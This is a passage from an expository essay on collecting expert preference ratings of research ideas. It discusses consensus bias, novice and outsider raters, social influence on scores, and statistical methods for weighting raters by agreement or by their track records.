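Personal loyalty could explain why co-authors were generous, but reviewers two steps away also gave higher scores than more distant reviewers, and they had less to gain than co-authors from helping the authors. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore suggest that many of these reviewers belonged to the authors' school of thought, meaning they shared their assumptions about theory and method. Neuroscientists disagree, for example, about how far findings in mice apply to humans, so a reviewer who trusts mouse experiments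 may sincerely judge a mouse study more valid than a skeptic would. The data fit this explanation, but some reviewers two steps away may also have known and liked the authors.

Drawing raters from rival schools would mostly cancel out these preferences. The 0.42-point difference is about half the standard deviation of first-round scores. In the worked example, a bonus of half a standard deviation for idea A would exactly offset idea B's advantage in merit. A panel drawn entirely from A's school would then choose B half the time, however many raters it had, while a panel of about 25 drawn equally from both schools would choose B 96% of the time.

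Excluding an author's close colleagues is therefore not enough. Collectors can use co-authorship records to check that their insiders aren't all connected to one another, and can ask raters which side they take in the field's main disputes. These steps may reduce the influence of any one school, but they can't remove beliefs that all the schools share.

### Junior raters

Students may know too little to review well, or may defer to their seniors. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues tested whether novices could review well for ICML, a large machine learning conference. In a practice round, 134 students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading US universities, each reviewed one paper. The team chose the 52 who wrote the best reviews, without looking at the scores these reviewers had given.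 Only 12% of those chosen met the conference's usual requirements for volunteers.

At the conference itself, the novices received reminders, examples of good practice and a senior researcher to answer questions. The researchers overseeing the reviews, who didn't know which reviewers were novices, rated the novices' reviews 2.26 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.08 for everyone else's. The novices' reviews were also about two thirds longer. Mentoring all 52 novices took about half as much work as one overseeing researcher normally does, so someone collecting preference data could feasibly do something similar.

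The comparison favoured the novices in several ways. They reviewed three papers each, while other reviewers averaged 5.4, and the papers matched their interests better. They may also have worked harder because it was their first conference. Selection and support can evidently produce careful junior reviewers, but senior researchers may give high marks to reviews that apply the field's usual standards, so a high rating doesn't show that a reviewer is free of consensus bias.

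The ICML scores don't support the claim that junior reviewers are harsher. The novices' average score was 3.34 out of 6, not significantly different from the other reviewers' 3.25. Within that second group, the volunteers were mostly early in their careers, and they gave slightly higher scores than the more senior invited reviewers (3.35 against 3.21). But average scores can't show whether juniors rank unconventional ideas higher, which a collector needs to know.

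The practice round also included a hidden experiment, in which Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020, *Prior and Prejudice*) told a random half of the novices that the paper they were reviewing had been rejected by another leading conference. These novices scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the other novices did (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). They also gave it lower marks for quality, significance and even clarity, although the text was the same. The difference in originality marks was smaller and not statistically significant.

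The novices evidently gave weight to an earlier verdict even though they could read the paper themselves. That can be sensible, since experienced reviewers may have found a real flaw. But the experiment included no senior reviewers, so we can't tell from it whether novices defer more than senior reviewers do.

There is little other evidence on this question. At the medical school, junior and senior raters did not differ significantly in how distance affected their scores, but Boudreau and colleagues don't report whether juniors penalised novelty less. The ICLR records described earlier suggest that less confident reviewers may rely more on well-known names. Juniors may be less confident, though the novices at ICML were not. A collector therefore has no strong reason to expect juniors to be more or less independent than seniors. Whoever the raters are, the collector should hide earlier rejections,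 citation counts and other signs of the field's opinion from them.

### Seeing other raters' scores

Other raters' scores also indicate what the field thinks. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested the effect of seeing such scores during a real grant competition. Medical school faculty rated applications and then saw scores supposedly from other reviewers, which the experimenters had randomly set higher or lower than the reviewer's own. According to a summary by Stelmakh and colleagues, 47% of reviewers changed their scores, and all but one of the changes were towards the invented scores.

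A reviewer who believed the scores were real had some reason to follow them, and grant panels usually try to reach agreement. But the scores contained no information about the applications, so moving towards them could not have made the reviews more accurate on average, though it would have made the reviewers appear to agree. In a preference dataset, the same process would spread one confident rater's mistake to the other raters.

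Critical scores may also influence raters more than favourable ones. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities rated 97 projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favourable ones. It made no measurable difference whether the other evaluators had expertise similar to their own.

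This could disadvantage ideas that divide raters. Suppose one rater gives the fungus proposal an 8 and another gives it a 3, while both give the root proposal 5.5. Each proposal averages 5.5. The raters then see each other's scores for the fungus proposal. The first rater lowers their score by 1.5 points to 6.5, and the second raises theirs by only 0.5 to 3.5. The fungus proposal now averages 5.0 and loses, although neither rater has learned anything about the proposal itself.

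Such caution would add to consensus bias if raters disagree more about unconventional ideas than about familiar ones. That seems likely, but at the medical school, scores varied no more for novel proposals than for others. The caution may affect controversial ideas whether or not they are familiar.

Raters who never communicate can't correct each other's misreadings, like those that Baig and colleagues' discussions brought out. Collectors can make such corrections possible by having raters share facts instead of scores. Each rater first submits an independent score. A moderator then passes on questions and factual claims, such as "the plan does include untreated wheat, on page 2" or "a 2019 trial tested this fungus in dry soil". Raters can revise their scores, and the collector keeps both versions. To test whether seeing other raters' scores makes raters more cautious, the collector can show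 a random half of the groups only the facts and the other half both the facts and the scores, then compare how much the ratings of controversial ideas fall in each half.

### Dividing the questions between raters

Researchers can ask insiders and outsiders different questions. No study described here measured how accurately each group judges each criterion, so any choice of which group judges which criterion relies on indirect evidence.

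An outsider is a good judge of clarity because she can't fill in missing steps from memory. She may also notice assumptions that insiders stopped questioning years ago, such as the belief that drought tolerance must depend on roots. But she is often guessing when she scores novelty or feasibility, because she may not know that someone tried the same treatment twenty years ago, or that the fungus it uses dies during transport.

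Choosing who should judge importance is harder. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest leaving it to senior researchers and having juniors check technical details such as proofs. Outsiders may miss why a result matters, but insiders may judge importance by what their own field works on. Li quotes an NIH reviewer, a specialist in neurotoxicology, who described thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". A compromise is to ask researchers from neighbouring fields and give them half a page of background checked by insiders from two rival schools.

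A mixed panel could work like this:

| Criterion | Who judges it | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Outsiders | What does the plan test, and what result does it predict? |
| Hidden assumptions | Outsiders | What does the plan take for granted without giving a reason? |
| Value of the answer | Researchers from neighbouring fields | How useful would a clear answer be, whichever way it came out? (0–5) |
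| Technical details | Trained juniors | Would any step fail, for example because there is no control group? |
| Earlier work | Insiders | Has anyone done this already? If so, name the study. |
| Feasibility | Insiders from rival schools | How likely is the project to give a clear answer? (0–100%) |

Insiders can answer the feasibility question without saying whether they believe the hypothesis, as with the question suggested earlier about distinguishing between two theories. Asking raters to name a study helps separate knowledge from habit, because a rater who only feels that an idea has been done before will have no study to name.

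Using different raters for different questions also keeps one rater's bad impression of a proposal from lowering its scores on every criterion, as may have happened in the resubmission experiment. An outsider's dislike of a proposal can't affect an insider's estimate of whether it will work, provided neither sees the other's answers.

The collector should run the clarity and technical checks before anyone gives a score, so that authors can correct unclear passages and small mistakes. If an unclear result is worth nothing, the project's expected value is the value of a clear answer multiplied by the chance of getting one. A collector who thinks failed projects are still informative would need a different formula.

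Suppose the raters give these answers:

| Proposal | Value of a clear answer | Chance of a clear answer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus | 4.5 | 70% | 3.15 |
| Roots | 3.0 | 90% | 2.70 |

The fungus proposal wins even though insiders think it is less likely to give a clear answer. Suppose one insider points to three earlier field trials in which the fungus died before anyone could measure its effect. If the insiders then lower their estimate to 40%, the fungus proposal drops to 1.80 and the root proposal wins. Insiders' experience can still decide the result, but they have to express it as a reason to doubt that this project will work.

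Multiplying two uncertain numbers combines their errors, so the panel can't be very small. Suppose nine raters answer each question, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.9 points for value and 21 percentage points for feasibility. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between the two proposals is about 0.5. The fungus proposal's original lead of 0.45 could easily be noise. Halving the standard error would take 36 raters for each question. A cheaper option is to use the mixed panel only for ideas on which ordinary raters disagree.

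Before relying on outsiders, a collector should test whether they treat novelty differently. In the data from Boudreau and colleagues, the estimated difference between the closest and most distant raters had a standard error of 1.06 points with 689 ratings. If precision improves with the square root of the number of ratings, reliably detecting a one-point difference would take about 6,000 ratings. Recruiting only the closest and most distant tenths of raters, and giving them only the most and least novel tenths of ideas, would reduce this to about 1,000, assuming the difference grows steadily with distance and novelty. If outsiders do rate novel ideas higher, they could be free of the field's habits or unable to see the flaws. To tell which, the collector will need to know how some of those ideas turned out.

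## Weighting raters by how well their past judgments turned out

Once a collector knows how some ideas turned out, they can give more weight to the raters who judged those ideas correctly. This helps only if some raters predict research results better than others and the collector can tell which ones.

### Who predicts research results well

Seniority seems to be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and nonexperts, including PhD students and online workers, to forecast how 15 payments and psychological nudges would affect people's effort on a simple task. Citations, academic rank, field and experience with the setting did not correlate with accuracy. Measures of the forecasters' effort, confidence and demonstrated forecasting ability predicted it better.

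Experts as a group made better forecasts than nonexperts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. The ranking result matters more to collectors because preference data consists of rankings. The average expert forecast also beat 96% of individual forecasts, which suggests that collectors gain more by averaging many people than by searching for the best one. These results may not carry over to specialist topics such as soil fungi, because most people can imagine how a payment would affect their own effort but have no similar experience to draw on for a fungus.

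People also show modest skill at predicting whether a published experiment's result will hold when researchers repeat it. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers found that people without a psychology PhD predicted the outcome correctly 59% of the time, or 67% when told how strong the original evidence was. Researchers surveyed by Dreber and colleagues for an earlier set of psychology replications were right 58% of the time. The two groups judged different studies, so these figures don't show that laypeople match experts.

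The test most similar to a preference dataset comes from Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language technology. Most had published on their assigned topic. The researchers read pairs of ideas from published papers and predicted which idea had performed better on a set of standard tests, spending about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote among each topic's five researchers was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%).

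Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate researcher in each topic after seeing the results, and these five scored 60%. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five independent coin-tossers would average 69%, so the 60% is no evidence that any of these researchers had skill that a collector could use.

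Wen and colleagues trained a language model on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and it got 29 of the 45 right (64.4%). With so few pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 50% to 78% for the model and 34% to 64% for the experts' majority. The model's 77% accuracy on the full test of 1,585 pairs is firmer evidence that a rater can learn from past outcomes. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas had little effect on its accuracy. On 33 pairs that each compared an unpublished idea with an existing method, it was right 21 times, which could be due to chance.

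### Weighting by seniority

A collector could give professors more weight than students without any record of past judgments. If rank is unrelated to accuracy, this wastes data. Suppose five professors each count three times as much as each of 20 students. The effective number of raters is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

(5 × 3 + 20 × 1)² / (5 × 3² + 20 × 1²) = 35² / 65 ≈ 19

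The 25 raters therefore reduce noise only as much as 19 equally weighted ones. The professors' share of the total weight also rises from 20% to 43%, so any bias they share distorts the results more. Seniority might still be useful for questions that depend on long experience, but the collector should test that before relying on it.

### Weighting by agreement

Agreement with other raters is easier to measure than accuracy, because it needs no outcomes. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979. In its full form, which *Generative Models for Learning from Crowds* (2017) sets out, each rater has a separate error rate for each possible true answer. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2018) describes a simpler "one-coin" version, in which each rater has a single accuracy. For preference pairs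 it works like this:

1. Treat the majority's choice in each pair as the provisional right answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy, p, from how often they chose the provisional answers.
3. Give each rater a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), add up the weights on each side of a pair, and convert the difference into a probability that each answer is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

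The weight in step 3 comes from Bayes' rule. If a rater is right with probability p, their vote multiplies the odds that their choice is correct by p/(1 − p). For independent raters these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

Weighting raters this way can work very well when they make independent errors and are usually better than chance. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the method's error rate is exponentially small under those conditions. The method can also identify raters who click at random, but it can give a rater less weight for being right when the others share a mistake.

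Suppose four conventional soil scientists and one dissenter rate ten pairs, each containing a familiar idea and an unfamiliar one. The familiar idea is better in six pairs, and all five raters choose it. The unfamiliar idea is better in the other four, but only the dissenter chooses it. The table shows the raters' weights based on agreement and the weights they would get if the collector knew the outcomes. Each rater's record includes one extra right answer and one extra wrong one, so that a perfect score doesn't produce an infinite weight.

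| | Each conventional rater | Dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Weight from agreement | 2.40 | 0.34 |
| Matches the outcome | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Weight from outcomes | 0.34 | 2.40 |

With agreement weights, the conventional side wins each disputed pair by 9.59 to 0.34. Repeating the steps doesn't change the winner, because the provisional answers stay the same. With outcome weights, the dissenter wins by 2.40 to 1.35.

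The method goes wrong because it assumes that raters err independently. Four independent raters would very rarely make the same four mistakes, so the calculation attributes the error to the dissenter. But the four share a habit, so their votes on these pairs carry little more information than one vote. Agreement weights can therefore make raters look expert because they share a common belief, so they are a bad choice for reducing consensus bias.

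Known answers can help weight raters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-checked labels to set the starting values when combining two AI models' classifications of code comments. For research ideas, the known answers would have to be real outcomes, because experts could make the same mistake as the raters. The collector should also keep those answers fixed throughout, because if they only set the starting values, later rounds could drift back towards the majority.

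### Surprisingly popular answers

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed another way to find a correct minority. Raters give their own answer and predict how many others will choose each option. The method selects the answer that is more popular than the raters predicted, even if most of them rejected it.

Suppose 30 of 100 raters prefer the fungus proposal to the root proposal. Those 30 know their view is unusual and predict on average that 25% of raters will share it. The other 70 predict 10% on average. The average prediction across all 100 raters is 14.5%, but 30% actually prefer the fungus proposal, so it is surprisingly popular and wins.

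The reasoning is that people who know something unusual often also know the common view, while people with the common view may not realise that anyone has a reason to disagree. For example, raters who have read an obscure field trial in which the fungus survived can foresee that most colleagues will choose roots. The method assumes that raters answer honestly, share a broadly similar picture of what evidence people might have, and draw sensible conclusions from that evidence.

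A false belief shared by a minority can produce the same numbers. If the 30 raters like the fungus because they heard a persuasive but false talk, they too may know that they are in the minority, and everyone else may underestimate how many people heard the talk. The method therefore helps only when the minority's information is good. Collectors could still use it to find pairs to review again, because asking raters for a prediction takes little effort. They should record the prediction separately from the preference, so that expecting to be in the minority doesn't discourage raters from answering.

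### Scoring forecasts against known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model, which organisations use in risk assessments, weights experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers become known later. For each quantity, an expert typically gives three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Their record on the test questions sets the weight of their answers to the questions the study is about.

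Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain the two scores that produce the weights. Statistical accuracy, also called calibration, measures how well an expert's stated probabilities fit what happened. The expert's three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If s is the share of N true answers that fell in each range, the usual test calculates:

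2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

The score is the chance, under a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large. A score near 1 means a close fit, while one near 0 means the stated probabilities are hard to believe.

The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with the plausible scale. If r is the share of that scale that each range covers, the score is Σ p ln(p/r), averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is the statistical accuracy score multiplied by the information score, but experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

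Here are two invented experts who each answer ten questions. The cautious expert's range from 5% to 95% covers half of the plausible scale, and the overconfident expert's covers a tenth:

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Overconfident | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 0.0001 | 1.76 | 0.0002 |

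The overconfident expert scores almost five times as high on information but thousands of times lower on statistical accuracy, so a narrow range can't make up for a bad record. To adapt this to research ideas, collectors can ask raters which idea they prefer and also ask for numbers that collectors can check later, such as the wheat yield with and without the fungus.

### How long a record needs to be

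If the data contains only choices between two ideas, collectors can use the one-coin weight and estimate p from outcomes instead of agreement. A rater who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, slightly more than two 60% raters combined.

A rater's measured accuracy over a short record depends largely on luck. If a rater's true accuracy is 60%, their measured accuracy after 30 scored pairs has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/30), or about 9 percentage points. About one time in six, that rater will get at least 21 pairs right and receive a weight of about 0.85 or more. About as often, they will get 15 or fewer right and receive a weight of zero or less.

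Suppose a collector wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% rater and a 70% rater, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if they are equally good. The number of pairs each rater needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350

The researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues took nine minutes per pair. At that rate, each rater would need about 53 hours to build such a record, and someone would also have to find out how all those ideas performed.

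The benefit may also be small. The next table shows how often a panel of 25 independent raters chooses the better idea. Five raters are right 70% of the time, and the accuracy of the other 20 varies:

| Accuracy of the other 20 | Equal weights | Ideal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 89% | 90% |
| 50% | 66% | 84% |

When every rater has some skill, weighting them by accuracy adds only about one percentage point to the panel's accuracy, even if each rater's accuracy is known perfectly. Weights help much more when most of the panel is guessing or shares a bias that makes them wrong more often than right. A collector should therefore run a small pilot first. If the raters turn out to be about equally accurate, it isn't worth spending years on their records.

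A collector with short records can pull each rater's estimated accuracy towards the group average, which statisticians call shrinkage:

adjusted accuracy = (k × group average + number right) / (k + number of pairs)

The value of k determines how much a rater's own record counts. If true accuracies average 60% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, k should be about 95. A rater who gets 21 of 30 pairs right then has an adjusted accuracy of 62.4% and a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.85 for the unadjusted 70%. If the rater has judged 350 pairs and got 70% right, the adjusted accuracy is 67.9% and the weight is 0.75.

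The collector can estimate the true spread by subtracting the variance due to luck from the variance of the raters' scores. If the scores on 30 pairs have a standard deviation of 10.2 points, their variance is 104. Luck accounts for about 80 of that, which leaves about 24, or a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. When luck explains the whole spread, the formula gives every rater the same weight.

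### Performance weights on new questions

Performance weights almost always look good on the questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, and performance weights beat equal weights on those questions in 32 of them. Researchers disagree about whether the advantage holds on new questions.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights. According to Colson and Cooke, he removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he checked, too few to rule out chance. In his reply, Cooke (2008) called performance on left-out questions the most important issue Clemen had raised, and said that his team routinely removed questions one at a time to check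 that their results were stable. Lin and Cheng later extended Clemen's test to 40 studies and found that the method did worse on questions left out of the weighting.

Clemen's test is somewhat biased against performance weights. Leaving out a question that an expert did badly on improves that expert's record, so the expert gets extra weight on that same question. This can matter when there are only about ten questions.

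Colson and Cooke avoided much of this problem by setting the weights with 80% of the test questions and predicting the other 20%, and they repeated this for every possible split of that size. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, where the score was statistical accuracy multiplied by information. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur about one time in a thousand.

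But performance weights did better because their forecasts were narrower. They were about twice as informative as equal weights but only three quarters as statistically accurate. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much narrow forecasts matter. A reward model has to rank ideas correctly, so a more relevant measure is which method's middle estimate came closer to the truth. Eggstaff and colleagues, whose work Colson and Cooke describe, tested this on older studies, and performance weights were closer in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reused the same few dozen studies in different combinations, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent tests would be.

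These studies used only 7 to 17 test questions each, far fewer than the 350 pairs calculated above. That could be enough because numerical forecasts provide more information than a choice between two options, and because the experts differed enormously. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. The weights may help mainly by removing badly overconfident people. But an expert whose wide ranges honestly reflect their uncertainty could still be poor at telling which of two ideas is better.

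When economists combine forecasts of growth or inflation, simple averages often do as well as averages with weights calculated to be optimal. A common explanation is that errors in estimating the weights cancel out the benefit. Equal weights are the safer starting point for research preferences. A collector should replace them only after weights shrunk toward equality have done better on pairs not used to set them.

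Clemen also questioned whether the classical model encourages experts to report what they believe. Colson and Cooke reply that its scores reward honesty in the long run. With preference data, raters' honesty also depends on which outcome the collector scores them against. A rater who knows that their future weight depends on citations has a reason to predict what will be popular instead of saying which idea is better.

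### Citations as a source of track records

Citations are plentiful, but using them to score raters can bring back prestige bias. In pairs of equally good ideas, one from a famous institute and one from a small college, the institute's paper might get more citations 70% of the time. A rater who always picks the famous institute would then score 70% and get a weight of 0.85, while a rater who looks only at merit would have no reason to favour either idea, score 50% and get a weight of 0.

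Hiding the names doesn't fully solve this, because raters can still do well by favouring the topics that famous institutes work on, like the citation-trained judges described earlier. Even if the collector compares only papers by authors with similar reputations, the raters who best predict their field's tastes will score highest.

### Test results as a source of track records

Published test results depend less on who wrote the paper. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collects pairs of AI research ideas from public leaderboards, which list how methods scored on the same test. Wen and colleagues took both results in each pair from a single paper, so that differences in experimental set-up wouldn't decide the winner. But researchers tend to publish new methods that beat older ones, so a rater could score well by always choosing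 the newer idea. The collector should therefore include pairs in which the older idea won and check accuracy on those separately. Wen and colleagues checked their model this way and found little difference in accuracy.

Replications check more directly whether a published finding is true, but they take longer and cover few topics. Some experiments produce outcomes within days. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had 24 AI researchers design experiments on eight machine learning problems, with at most five days for each attempt. An AI coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill had little effect on the result. The best human attempts used 2.3 times as much computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) as Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 AI models tested, to reach a comparable score. A collector could build raters' track records from tasks like these, but Jaffe and Sherburn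 chose problems with quick, checkable results, whereas a soil trial may need several growing seasons.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from their earlier blind review to see how the ideas turned out. The researchers chose topics they knew, and each then received a random idea without learning whether it came from a human or an AI. They could change experimental details but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind.

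| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Their lower scores after execution were not significantly different from the human scores when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. The AI scores fell partly because the first reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how interesting that would be, while reviewers after execution could see weak results and missing comparisons.

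Scores before execution were poor predictors of scores afterwards. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. For excitement among AI ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas that reviewers found most exciting beforehand tended to score lower afterwards. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about −0.48 to 0.32 for the AI ideas' overall scores and −0.32 to 0.57 for the human ideas'. Each idea also had only a few reviews, and noise in those reviews would make any real relationship look weaker.

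The scores given after execution are still opinions, even though the reviewers had seen results. Effectiveness is the closest to an objective outcome, since it is based on whether the method beat established alternatives. A collector who scores raters against the later novelty or excitement ratings would partly be measuring their agreement with another panel, and the raters and the panel could share a bias.

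Building usable track records would also take a lot of work. The 79 experts in the study's original review wrote fewer than four reviews each, and most of the ideas they judged were never carried out, so their individual records are far too short to use. If each of 350 pairs contained two new ideas, executing all 700 at 103 hours each would take about 72,000 hours, or 36 years of full-time work. The same results could be used to score any number of raters, and reusing ideas in several pairs would reduce the work. But overlapping pairs add less information, because an unexpected result for one idea affects every pair that includes it.

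### The ideas nobody tests

Outside such experiments, researchers mostly carry out the ideas they already like, so few mistaken rejections show up in a rater's record. Suppose 30 of 100 unconventional proposals would work, and a conventional panel approves five, of which three succeed. The panel's recorded success rate is 60%, even though it rejected 27 proposals that would have worked. A dissenter who recognised ten of those 27 gets no credit because nobody carried them out.

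Si and colleagues largely avoided this by choosing ideas for execution without regard to their ratings, although 23 of the 66 researchers who started did not finish, and one idea was too vague to carry out. A collector with less money could test all the favoured ideas and a random tenth of the rest, then count each result from the random tenth ten times. This would give a noisy but unbiased estimate of how well raters judged the whole set. Without testing some rejected ideas, weighting raters by track record could increase consensus bias.

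A good forecaster may still be a poor judge of what is worth studying. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but *TasteVal* sets the problem in advance and tests only the other two skills. Wen and colleagues count the idea that wins on more tests as the better one, so a minor adjustment that raises scores slightly can beat an idea that explains why existing methods fail.

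Collectors can limit this problem by using track records only for the kind of question that produced them. In the mixed panel from the previous section, later results can show which insiders are good at estimating a project's chance of giving a clear answer, so it makes sense to weight those estimates by past performance. Estimates of the answer's value should keep equal weights, because a soil scientist who is good at predicting whether a fungus will survive the summer may know no more than anyone else about how much farmers need it.
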